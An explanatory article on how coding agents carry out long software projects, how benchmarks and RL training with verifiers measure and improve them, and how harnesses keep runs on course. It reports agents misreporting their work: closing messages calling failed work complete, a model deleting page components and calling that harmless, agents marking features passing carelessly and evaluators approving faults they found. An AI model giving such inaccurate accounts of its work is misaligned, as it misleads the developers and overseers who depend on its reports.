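# How coding models carry out long software projects, how this is measured, and what it leaves to the user

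## From answering a prompt to carrying out a project

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write and change software. In the early 2020s, programmers mostly used such models to produce one piece of code at a time. By late 2026, a person can give an agent a goal, such as moving an old web application to a new framework, and leave it to work for hours, occasionally days. The agent reads the existing code, plans, edits files, runs tests and fixes what fails, with little or no human help. It then returns the changed files and a message describing the changes.

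### One request, handled two ways

Suppose a small company has a note-taking app that works only with an internet connection. The company wants people to be able to write notes on a train and find them later on their other devices, so its developer types "add offline sync to this app".

In a chat window, the model receives that sentence and any code the developer pastes in, and returns one answer, perhaps an explanation and two hundred lines of code. The developer has to make every change to the app and test whether it works. They work out which files the new code belongs in, copy it across, and start the app. It crashes because the notes have no last-edited time, so the developer pastes the error message back into the chat.

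With an agent, the developer types the same sentence into a program that can access the folder containing the app's code. The model first outputs a request to list the files, then a request to open the one that saves notes. Over the next hour or two, the agent adds storage on the phone, a queue of unsent changes and a routine that sends the queue when the connection returns. It runs the app's tests, finds that two now fail, and fixes the cause. It then sends a message that offline sync is in place.

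The developer copied no code and may not have watched the agent work, but someone still has to decide what happens when a user edits the same note on two devices while both are offline. The app could keep the newer version, keep both, or try to merge them. If the request doesn't specify, the agent's code will determine what happens, and the developer may learn of the choice only when a user loses a paragraph. The developer also has to check whether the new code does what the message describes.

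Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, documents a run of this kind on a larger scale. Choi gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an empty folder and asked it to build a graphic design tool. The agent worked for about 25 hours without interruption and produced about 30,000 lines of code. Choi's own work was mostly preparing a written specification, with goals, constraints and a list of checks headed "done when", and a plan that divided the job into milestones, each with commands for verifying it. Choi described the result as "not perfect or production-ready", though it worked well enough to test. This is a single run that OpenAI published to promote its own product, so it is evidence that such runs can happen but little evidence of how often they go well.

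### The parts of a run

People who build these systems now largely agree on what "agent" means. Willison (2025), who had crowdsourced 211 definitions, wrote in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Outside the field, many people use the word to mean a software replacement for an employee, which is a much larger claim.

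A language model can only produce text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of longer ones. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command, open a file or search the web. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex. The harness builds a prompt from the user's instruction, a list of available tools and some facts about the computer, and sends it to the model. If the output is a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. For example, when a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file, the model first writes a command that prints the file. It can start on the diagram only on the next pass, when the file's contents are in the prompt.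 The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

The prompt grows with every result, so a long run can fill the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including its own output. A run can involve hundreds of tool calls, so the harness has to shorten the record from time to time. The stopping rule matters more to the user, because in this basic loop the work ends with the model's closing message, without any check that the message is true.

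A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the point where the agent stops. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* shows that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Researchers therefore run each task several times. Their scores measure the model and harness together, because the agent needs both to do the task.

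Researchers score a run with a verifier, a program that inspects the result and ignores the agent's final message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. A verifier for offline sync might start two copies of the app, disconnect both, edit notes on each, reconnect them and compare the notes.

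If the agent could read those checks while it worked, it could write code that handled only those notes. Test designers guard against this with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) often also supplies public checks so that an agent can confirm its reading of the instruction, but it scores most tasks on different, hidden cases.

### Three ways to measure length

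Talk of agents that "work for days" or do "weeks of work" mixes up the time a skilled person would need for a task, the time the agent spends on it, and the number of tokens the agent uses.

The time a model takes on a project can differ enormously from the time a human would need. In *MirrorCode*, a test by the research group Epoch AI, agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the original source code. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild one of these programs, a bioinformatics toolkit called gotree with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251, and its best attempts failed one test out of 2,001. Any ratio between the two times is rough, because the model's time was measured but the human's is an estimate with a wide range.

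In March 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed rating models by the difficulty of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in expert working time, at which it is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects reading this as the time an agent can work unattended, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

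A task is long in this sense only if its parts also depend on one another. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up. Offline sync is harder to divide, because a choice made in the first hour about how to store notes constrains the code written in the fifth hour to merge them. A long-horizon task is connected work like this that would take a skilled person many hours to many weeks.

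The agent's own running time depends heavily on which company serves the model and how, so METR does not publish it. Many test runs are fairly short. *SWE-Residual* (2026) draws on runs by DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models. The medians were 47.7 minutes and 134 steps on DeepSWE, a set of feature requests for existing projects, and 15.5 minutes and 24 steps on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. One MirrorCode run, however, lasted 19 days. Longer runs are not necessarily better. When Zeng and colleagues compared sessions by the same model on the same request, those that passed and those that failed lasted about equally long.

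Token count is the measure most directly tied to cost. Choi's 25-hour run used about 13 million tokens, or roughly half a million an hour. Epoch AI now allows up to 10 billion for a single MirrorCode attempt. An agent can use many tokens without making progress, so a large count shows only that the model processed and produced a lot of text.

### From single functions to whole programs

Tests of coding models have grown along with the work the models do, and the early tests are now mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of these, HumanEval, along with a model called Codex (OpenAI later reused the name for its agent). HumanEval consists of 164 hand-written problems, each requiring a single Python function. In one, the function must return the sum of all the odd numbers in even positions in a list.

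A program then runs the model's function against an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Chen and colleagues scored code by running it because very different programs can do the same job, and they found that wrong programs often looked more like the reference answer than right ones did. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first try. With 100 tries per problem, it produced at least one working answer for 70.2%. The model could not correct itself between tries because it never saw the error messages that an agent's loop supplies.

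Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from real software projects. They started with about 90,000 code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with tests for the fix. The model receives the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, and has to write the change. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, while the human fixes average only 32.8 lines. An issue counts as solved if the model's change passes the tests for that issue and doesn't break tests that passed before.

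The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. Part of the problem was that these models were not yet working as agents. A search routine chose which files to give the model, and at one common setting it missed every relevant file in almost half the cases. The model then had to write its fix in a single response. Even when given the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%, so poor search explains only some of the failure.

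Some of the tasks were also unfair. OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of them and in August 2024 published 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. This was the standard benchmark for coding models for two years, and Anthropic says scores on it rose from 40% to over 80% in a single year. A table in the November 2026 paper *From Repositories to Training Environments* lists 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 96.2% for GPT-5.6-sol. The test is close to saturated, meaning that scores are too near the maximum to distinguish strong models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, the same table lists 79.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 64.6% for GPT-5.6-sol.

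A score of 96% is higher than a solver who knew only the issue text should reach. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the full 500. In one case, the tests call a function by a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix fails unless it happens to use the same name. A solver with only the issue text would fail most of these flawed tasks and score around 84%. To reach 96%, a model must pass at least 62 of the 82, even if it passes every other task.

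Skilful guessing may explain some of that, but memorization probably explains more, because the projects and their fixes are public and end up in training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. It stopped reporting the score in February 2026. The rise from 2% to 96% reflects a large gain in ability, but the last part of that rise is weak evidence of further improvement.

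Newer tests, most of them from 2025 and 2026, involve larger tasks. Some, like MirrorCode, require the agent to write a whole program. Others chain requests together, so the agent has to keep building on its own earlier code, and scores on these tests are still far from the maximum. On Multi-step SWE, where each task consists of 5 to 15 dependent requests, the best model met every requirement in only 18.5% of its runs.

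All these tests rely on a program to check whether the work is right. No program can check whether offline sync resolves conflicts in a way that suits the app's users, or whether the next developer can follow the code. METR calls its own tasks "cleaner" than real work and has found that agents do worse on messier ones, so it is unclear how far success on checkable tasks carries over to ordinary engineering.

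An agent's final message is a poor guide to whether its work is finished. Zeng and colleagues looked at steps where this message presented the work as complete and mentioned no shortcoming. Of those steps, 57% failed verification, compared with 65% of all steps. Zeng and colleagues had a verifier, but the developer of the note-taking app has only the code and the message, and needs some other way to check whether the work is finished.

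## How a coding agent works through a task, and how models are trained to do it

The program that lets a language model act as a coding agent can be very short. In outline, the loop that Bolin describes for Codex looks like this:

```
prompt = instructions + list of tools + facts about the computer + user's request
repeat:
    output = model(prompt)
    if output is a message to the user:
        show the message and stop
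    result = carry out the tool call in output
    prompt = prompt + output + result
    if prompt is close to the length limit:
        prompt = shorter version of prompt
```

This code has no step for planning, testing or repairing. The loop handles a command that runs the tests the same way as one that lists files. An agent plans and tests only if the model outputs the tool calls to do so, which depends on the prompt's instructions and how developers trained the model.

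### One run, step by step

Choi describes the 25-hour Codex run as a repeated cycle of planning, editing the code, running tools such as tests, looking at the results, fixing what failed and updating the progress notes. A smaller job, like adding offline sync to the note-taking app, goes through the same stages and can go wrong at any of them.

The agent starts by reading the request and the code. In Codex, the first prompt also lists the folders the agent may change and states when it must ask permission. Codex has tools for running commands, updating a plan and searching the web, and users can add others.

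A requirement can get lost between this stage and the finished code. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) studies runs by Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. One request listed 20 requirements, and the eighteenth was that two functions belong to a particular object. The model wrote both functions but left them outside the object. Its code passed 121 of 137 hidden tests and failed the 16 that called the functions as part of that object.

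The agent may also need facts that are in neither the request nor the files it has opened, such as how the app's database handles two changes at once. It can search the code, run a small experiment or look online. If it finds no answer, it may guess. In one physics task, Kimi had no access to the reference functions and assumed that a two-dimensional problem was effectively one-dimensional. It then checked its solver against data built on the same assumption, so the check could not expose the mistake.

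Once the prompt contains the request and the relevant code, the model can write a plan. In Codex, it does this with an ordinary tool call that produces a list of steps. Choi kept a more detailed plan in a file. Its milestones were small enough to finish in one pass through the cycle, and it included notes on past decisions so that the agent would not keep reversing them. A plan can also lock in a bad design. If the plan for offline sync leaves out last-edited times, the agent may not notice until it starts work on merging.

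The model then outputs edits, and the harness applies them to the files. New code can fulfill the request and still damage something else. One task was to stop a website's pages from shifting as they load, without removing any visible elements. Kimi stopped the shifting partly by deleting two components, and labeled the deletion harmless in its final review. Choi instructed Codex to keep its changes within scope, which should make this kind of damage less likely.

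The agent then runs tests, but passing them is reassuring only if they cover the whole request. In another of the tasks that Mehta and colleagues examined, both named and unnamed functions had to accept default values. Kimi wrote code that handled only unnamed functions. It also tested only unnamed functions, so its tests could not reveal the gap, and the code failed the hidden tests.

If a test fails, the agent uses the error message to repair the code. Under the stop-and-fix rule in Choi's plan, Codex ran commands after each milestone to check the code for common mistakes, run the tests and build the program, and it had to repair any failure before moving on. This keeps later code from building on a known fault, but it misses any fault that the commands can't detect.

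The agent's last step is to decide when to stop, and it sometimes stops too early. Much of the work that agents get wrong is nearly finished. In 83 failed runs by Kimi on DeepSWE, the median run passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of the runs passed every test of existing features. A developer who tries out such code will probably see it work and can easily overlook the missing part.

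### Training on scored attempts

Developers train models to handle these stages better by having them attempt tasks that a program, called a verifier, can score. The model attempts each task several times, and the verifier scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards; the scores are the rewards.

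Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi in this way on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Each training step used 16 tasks, with eight runs on each. The agent saw neither a correct solution nor the tests for the new behaviour. The verifier ignored the closing message, so whether an agent reported its shortcomings there had no effect on its reward.

A raw score does not show how good a run was, because passing half the tests may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. A common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) therefore compares runs on the same task. It gives each run an advantage:

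**advantage = (run's score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation**

The group is the set of runs on the same task. Suppose an agent runs four times on a task with 12 requirements, and only the first run meets them all without breaking anything. With pass/fail scoring, the runs score 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful run gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each failed run gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

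The training program then makes the tokens the model wrote in the first run more probable and those in the other three less probable. A larger advantage leads to a larger change, up to a limit. The program ignores text from tools, since the model did not write it.

### Why one score at the end is a weak signal

Runs on these tasks often contain hundreds of actions, and a large project can take thousands. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) explains that every action in a run receives the same advantage because the score rates the run as a whole. A successful run may include long searches that led nowhere, and the update makes those searches more likely too. A failed run may have found the right file and fixed most of the problem. But if another run in the group succeeded, all the failed runs get the same negative advantage, however much each got right, as *Learning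 from Failures* (2026) points out. The difficulty of working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

Long tasks also produce few successes to learn from. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that one wrong decision can reduce a run's score to zero after hours of correct work. Suppose each action has an independent 0.3% chance of introducing an error that the agent never repairs. A run of 100 actions would then succeed about 74% of the time, and a run of 1,000 actions about 5% of the time. If the model attempted each 1,000-action task eight times, all eight runs would fail for 66% of tasks. When all eight fail, every score equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those runs.

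The wasted runs are expensive. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to build whole programs, using 16 runs on each of 24 tasks for every batch. A run took about 29 minutes on average, and its final tests took another five. Some developers save money by dropping tasks the model is unlikely to learn from. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, removes tasks that the current model either solves reliably or never solves, but this also removes the hardest tasks.

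Training on pass/fail scores can make an agent worse at some tasks. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with ordinary GRPO, its solve rate rose from 62.7% to 74.5% on a hard version of SWE-bench Pro. But its solve rate fell from 37.2% to 33.6% on DeepSWE and from 49.4% to 39.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The training tasks were fixes to existing projects, much like those in SWE-bench Pro, so the model may have improved at that kind of work at the expense of others.

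### Partial scores and credit for single steps

A simple remedy is partial credit. Mehta and colleagues scored each run by the share of requested checks it passed, but gave it zero if it failed any test of existing behaviour. The table shows both kinds of score for the four runs above.

| Run | Result | Pass/fail score | Advantage | Partial score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Met all 12 requirements | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.26 |
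| 2 | Met 9 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | +0.63 |
| 3 | Met 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.63 |
| 4 | Met all 12 but broke an old feature | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.26 |

With partial scores, the second run has a positive advantage, and the fourth comes last even though it met every requirement. If the first run had also missed a requirement, pass/fail scoring would have produced four zeros and no update, but partial scores would still have ranked the runs. Every action within a run still gets the same advantage.

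After this training, Kimi solved more tasks on all six tests that Mehta and colleagues tried. Its solve rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, which asks for complete systems that take hours to build, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one. The smallest gain, from 60.1% to 64.8%, was on SWE-bench Pro, whose format closely matches the training tasks, so the model learned more than how to handle that format. The median DeepSWE run also fell from 150 steps to 98.

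The trained model seemed to check its work more thoroughly. In one task, it had to write a program that unpacks compressed files and had no existing program to compare against, so it first wrote a compressor to create test files. But Mehta and colleagues chose such examples from tasks that only the trained model had solved, so the examples do not show how often its habits changed. They also trained only one model with one kind of score, so it is unclear how much partial credit contributed. All three researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks and supplied the ones in this experiment.

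Badly designed partial credit can reward the wrong behaviour. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes an agent for phone apps that earned one point for each approved step and ten points for completing the task, with at most 30 steps per run. A long run that never completed the task could therefore earn more than a short run that completed it.

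Cui and colleagues credit individual steps in a way that avoids this problem. Whenever the agent changes the code, their system makes the same change in a second copy of the project and runs the tests there while the agent keeps working. For whole-program tasks, a step earns 0.1 for each additional test that passes, up to 0.3, and loses 0.1 for each additional failure, up to 0.6. An agent that breaks ten tests and then repairs them loses 0.6 and regains only 0.3, so it cannot raise its score this way. The steps before an edit get a small share of its credit, since a good edit often depends on them.

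Cui and colleagues tested step-by-step credit on NL2Repo-Bench, where an agent has to build a complete project from a written description. The original model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 25.7. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 28.0, and step-by-step credit raised it to 33.1. GRPO also lengthened the average run from 107 turns to 124, while step-by-step credit shortened it to 90. The scores are probably a little high, because they saved several versions of each model during training and reported the best one.

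Liu and colleagues instead try to turn failed runs into successes. Their system saves the files and the conversation after every turn. If the first two runs at a task both fail, the model reads the verifier's report, picks earlier points to return to and writes a new next action for each. The agent continues from those points without repeating the earlier work. Training on these runs raised Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate to 84.3% on the hard version of SWE-bench Pro, 40.7% on DeepSWE and 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Unlike ordinary GRPO, it improved the model's results on all three tests, and each training step took 2.3 hours instead of 3.8.

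The details in the verifier's report made a large difference. In a separate experiment without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of DeepSWE tasks in a single run and 85.8% when it could try again with the full report. When it could try again but was told only that the run had failed, and not which tests, it solved 53.1%. A developer without a good set of tests cannot give an agent such detailed feedback.

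### Producing training tasks in bulk

A training task needs a written request, an environment where the project runs, and a verifier. Just getting an unfamiliar project to run can require an expert, so researchers now use agents to prepare tasks from public repositories, which store a project's code and its history of changes.

*SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a system for this at the Chinese company Baidu. An agent first installs whatever a project needs until its tests run and give readable results, whether or not they pass. The system can then produce several kinds of task:

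- **Small bugs.** A program swaps an operator or deletes a condition, or a language model adds a subtle error. The system keeps the bug only if a test that used to pass now fails.
- **Bugs with distant effects.** An agent makes a plausible change that causes a failure elsewhere in the program. Another agent writes a bug report that describes the symptoms without revealing the cause.
- **Missing code.** The system empties a group of related functions, and the agent being trained has to write them again from a requirements document.

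The system can use only bugs that an existing test detects, which may exclude the subtlest ones. Baidu's team reports no training results or benchmark scores, so it is unclear how much these tasks help.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeNovoSWE*, produced 4,818 tasks in which an agent must rebuild an entire project from documentation. They ran each project's tests to find which functions the tests use, and language models wrote documentation for those functions. One agent then looked for missing details that would make the task unfair, and another filled them in. The researchers deleted the code, its stored copies and its change history, and blocked commands that could download the original. Half the tasks have at least 79 tests.

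Zhao and colleagues used these tasks to train models by imitation, without reinforcement learning. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted each task three to six times, and smaller models learned to reproduce about 11,000 of the better runs. Few runs on the most complex projects passed every test, so the researchers accepted runs that passed at least 60% of the tests on the hardest tasks, but required at least 90% on the easiest.

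Pipelines like this one discard projects that turn out to be unsuitable. *From Repositories to Training Environments* describes RepoFactory, which revises them instead. An agent can change the original program, its description and its tests over as many as 12 rounds, to increase a quality score:

**Q = A × C × S**

A is 1 if the original program gets full marks and an empty folder gets none, and 0 otherwise. C measures how closely the parts of the program depend on each other. It is the share of all pairs of functions in which the first can reach the second through a chain of calls. S measures the size of the job:

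**S = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of outside libraries) − 2**

A project with the median length of 4,200 lines and five outside libraries has an S of 3.62 + 0.78 − 2 = 2.40. The agent first repairs tasks with an A of 0 and then tries to raise C or S, keeping a revision only if it raises the intended value. The program can compute all three values without having an agent attempt the task, which saves a lot of time. In a sample of 500 projects, up to three rounds of repair raised the number of usable tasks from 169 to 347. RepoFactory has produced 10,159 tasks.

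The RepoFactory team also trained its models by imitation, using 10,947 runs by Qwen3.8-Max. The table shows the models' scores on NL2Repo-Bench and Doc2Repo before and after training. Doc2Repo is a set of 50 tasks in which agents build projects from documentation. "Evolution" refers to the rounds of revision.

| Training tasks | Model | Doc2Repo | NL2Repo-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeNovoSWE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.8 → 47.2 | 4.3 → 23.0 |
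| DeNovoSWE | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 43.8 → 50.0 | 23.5 → 27.1 |
| RepoFactory without evolution | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | not reported | 23.8 → 41.3 |
| RepoFactory with evolution | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | not reported | 23.8 → 46.4 |

DeNovoSWE's largest gain came from an older model that could barely do these tasks before training. The newer model gained only 6.2 and 3.6 points. Cui and colleagues used 3,675 of DeNovoSWE's tasks for reinforcement learning, and they also tested its imitation-trained model in their own harness. That model scored 29.4 on NL2Repo-Bench, compared with 28.0 for ordinary GRPO and 33.1 for step-by-step credit. Its score may have been lower because it was trained in a different harness.

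RepoFactory's gains on NL2Repo-Bench are much larger than DeNovoSWE's for similar models, but better tasks may explain only part of the difference. RepoFactory also used a stronger teacher, Qwen3.8-Max, which scores 55.9 on that test, compared with 38.5 for DeNovoSWE's teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the harnesses differed. The 5.1-point gain from evolution is better evidence that the tasks matter, because both versions used the same starting model and harness. RepoFactory also collected runs from the same teacher on six other public task sets, and none of them raised the score above 25.2. Those sets consist mainly of repairs to existing projects, which suggests that practice at fixing bugs teaches a model little about building a whole program.

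Transfer in the other direction was somewhat better. Models trained on RepoFactory's whole-program tasks gained 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, 5.2 on SWE-bench Pro and 6.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but only 1.3 on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Evolution accounted for 0.2 to 2.5 points of each gain.

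## Keeping a long run on course: stored notes, several agents and separate checking

Even a well-trained model will fill its context window many times on a project that takes days, and each time the harness has to drop some of the contents. The agent may then repeat work, reverse an earlier decision or lose track of a requirement. Harnesses for long projects therefore store notes outside the conversation. Many also divide the work among several agents and have one of them check the result.

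### What carries over between sessions

The simplest remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the conversation so far and the run continues from that summary. In the offline sync job, a summary might record that notes now have a last-edited time but leave out why the agent took that time from the server instead of the phone. The agent could later switch to the phone's clock, which may be wrong.

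Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to predict which details later steps will need. A harness can recover discarded text only if it stored a copy, so Anthropic's hosted agents keep a complete log of each run outside the context window. The harness can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before an error. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event.

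Compaction also does not always stop a model from wrapping up unfinished work as its context window fills. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this habit "context anxiety" and reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it so often that compaction alone was not enough. Anthropic's harness therefore ended the session and started a new one with an empty context window, which is called a context reset. The new session has only the project's files to work from, so the model must write good notes there before the old session ends.

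Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, compares work spread over many context windows to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the last one. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of its chat website, claude.ai, in this way. The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half written, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, a new session would find a lot of working code and declare the job done.

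Anthropic's remedy was to use the first session only for preparation. That session writes a progress log, a list of features and a script that starts the app. It also saves a first version of the project with Git, a program that records changes to the code. For the chat website, the list had over 200 features, each with steps for checking it and initially labelled "failing". In the offline sync job, one entry might be that a note edited on a train appears on the user's laptop after the phone reconnects.

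Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees, set out what every later session does:

1. Find the project folder and read the progress log.
2. Start the app and run a quick test, to confirm that it works before changing anything.
3. Choose one feature that still has the label "failing".
4. Write the code and try out the feature in a web browser.
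5. If the feature works, save the new version and change the label to "passing".
6. If any features remain, hand over to a new session.

With this list, a new session doesn't have to judge whether the project is complete by looking at the code. Anthropic stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. But the agent that writes the code also changes the labels. If it checks a feature carelessly in step 4, it may label the feature "passing" when it doesn't work, and later sessions will have no reason to look at that feature again.

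*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added more detailed records to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent keeps its current theory of the problem in a single line and logs findings, edits, test results and decisions. It also notes which parts of the project depend on each other and which procedures have repeatedly failed. Fixed rules copy the current theory and the latest events into a short brief, so no model has to summarise the history.

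The notes on dependencies are meant to keep an agent from leaving a change half finished. Suppose the agent changes the function that saves a note, so that any code calling it must now also supply a time. The harness searches the project for code, tests and documentation that may use the function. The agent looks at each result and records whether it has dealt with it. If signs of trouble accumulate, such as repeated reads of the same file, a separate session can reread the whole log and add at most three reminders to the brief.

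Zou and colleagues compared Claude Code with and without these additions, using Claude Sonnet 5 both times. In RefactorBench, the model must make a series of changes to a project's structure; in Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, it must complete long command-line tasks; and in ChainSWE, it must fix several related bugs.

| Test | Measure | Claude Code | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench | Series completed in full | 29.4% | 35.3% |
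| RefactorBench | Follow-up changes made correctly | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (five tasks) | Mean reward | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE | Bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE | Working tests broken | 16 | 23 |

The gain in follow-up changes is the most convincing, because the dependency notes are meant to help with those changes. It came from imports and documentation, while the score for updating code that calls a changed function stayed at 93.3%. The gain in completed series may be just one series, since 29.4% and 35.3% match 5 and 6 out of 17. The agent also broke more working tests on ChainSWE, and its runs took 28% longer there and 38% longer on RefactorBench.

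Zou and colleagues tested only the complete system, so it is unclear which records helped. The runs were also fairly short, averaging less than nine minutes on RefactorBench and less than seven on ChainSWE. On ChainSWE, the agent worked through all the bugs in a chain in one session, so those results provide no evidence about notes passed between sessions.

Individual runs show how a record can help. In one ChainSWE task, both versions of the agent made too broad a change to a program that reads database queries. Claude Code stopped after the tests for the reported bug passed, although its change had broken ten other tests. With StateHarness, the agent had a record that related tests had passed earlier and an instruction to run the tests for any file it changed. It found a test that now failed and narrowed the fix. In another task, however, the agent recorded that its results had missed their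 targets but stopped anyway.

### When the notes are wrong

A session that relies on stored notes will also repeat the mistakes in them. Prabaker and Wilson report that the long feature lists of Anthropic's earlier harness could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. Suppose the first session on offline sync writes in the list that the newer version of a note always replaces the older one. Later sessions will build that rule, test it and mark it as passing, because the tests come from the same list. A user who edits a note on two devices will then lose one of the edits.

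Software can catch only some of these errors. StateHarness checks that each record has the right format and that the agent has not deleted old log entries, but it cannot check whether the agent interpreted its findings correctly. Prabaker and Wilson warn that summaries can also drift away from what happened. Each summary leaves something out, and the next builds on what remains.

In *Harness-of-Harness*, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how much an outdated plan worsens results. Their system, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, takes a coding agent through repeated rounds of planning, coding and testing, each starting with the code and test report from the previous round. They ran it with Codex and GPT-5.5 on 45 tasks from GameCraft-Bench, where an agent builds a playable game from a description, and then removed one feature of the system at a time.

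| Version | Score out of 100 | Tokens per task (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, three rounds | 71.52 | 8.41 |
| First plan kept for all three rounds | 63.39 | 7.56 |
| New plans, made without the last test report | 65.23 | 7.46 |
| New plans, but code rebuilt from nothing each round | 63.67 | 11.12 |
| Codex alone, told twice to continue | 58.24 | 6.33 |
| Codex alone, one pass | 49.58 | 2.59 |

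The full system scored 59.71 after its first round, so the next two rounds added about 12 points. When the system kept its first plan, those rounds added only about 4, assuming the first round went equally well. Planning without the latest test report lowered the score by about 6 points. In these tasks, much of the value of stored information came from replacing it as the project changed.

Developers have found some ways to keep notes current. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a project at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, where agents frequently rewrite their notes file instead of adding to the end of it. Anthropic's later harness regularly puts the original specification back into each agent's prompt, so the agents do not have to rely on summaries of it. It also keeps that specification general, because if the first agent settled technical details and got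 one wrong, the error would spread to everything that followed.

### Why a separate agent checks the work

An agent that reviews its own work tends to approve it. When Anthropic asked agents to evaluate what they had built, the agents praised it even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A separate copy of the same model also tends to judge model-written text and code leniently. But Anthropic found that it could make a separate evaluator strict by changing its instructions, which was much easier than making a builder critical of its own work.

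Anthropic's harness has three agents with separate context windows. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. A builder writes the code, one feature at a time. An evaluator clicks through the running app in a browser as a user would and grades the result. If any grade falls below a set threshold, the builder gets a list of faults and has to try again.

The specification is too general to test directly, so the builder and the evaluator first agree on what will count as finished. The builder proposes a feature and a way to show that it works. The evaluator objects if the tests are weak or leave out an important case, and they exchange files until they agree. For offline sync, they might require that two disconnected phones can edit the same note without losing either edit. The evaluator's job is to look for such cases, but it could still miss one.

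In one comparison, Anthropic asked both a single agent and the three agents to build a program for making simple video games. The single agent's app looked plausible and had tools for drawing characters and building levels, but when Anthropic's engineer tried to play a game, the characters on screen did not respond to the keyboard. The three agents turned the same one-sentence request into 16 features and built an app whose games worked, though the character could sink into a platform and one wall was too high to jump. The evaluator had checked 27 requirements for the level editor alone.

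The three-agent run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single-agent run. It attempted more and had far more time to find mistakes. Anthropic did not give the single agent the same budget, and the engineer who designed the harness also judged the results. The comparison shows that someone has to play the game to find out whether it works, but not that three agents are the cheapest way to get a working game.

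The evaluator also needed a lot of correction. Early versions found real faults, then gave reasons why the faults did not matter and approved the work. They often tried only the obvious actions and missed faults in less common ones. Several times, Anthropic's engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements a person would disagree with, and changed its instructions. The evaluator still missed some faults in deeply nested features.

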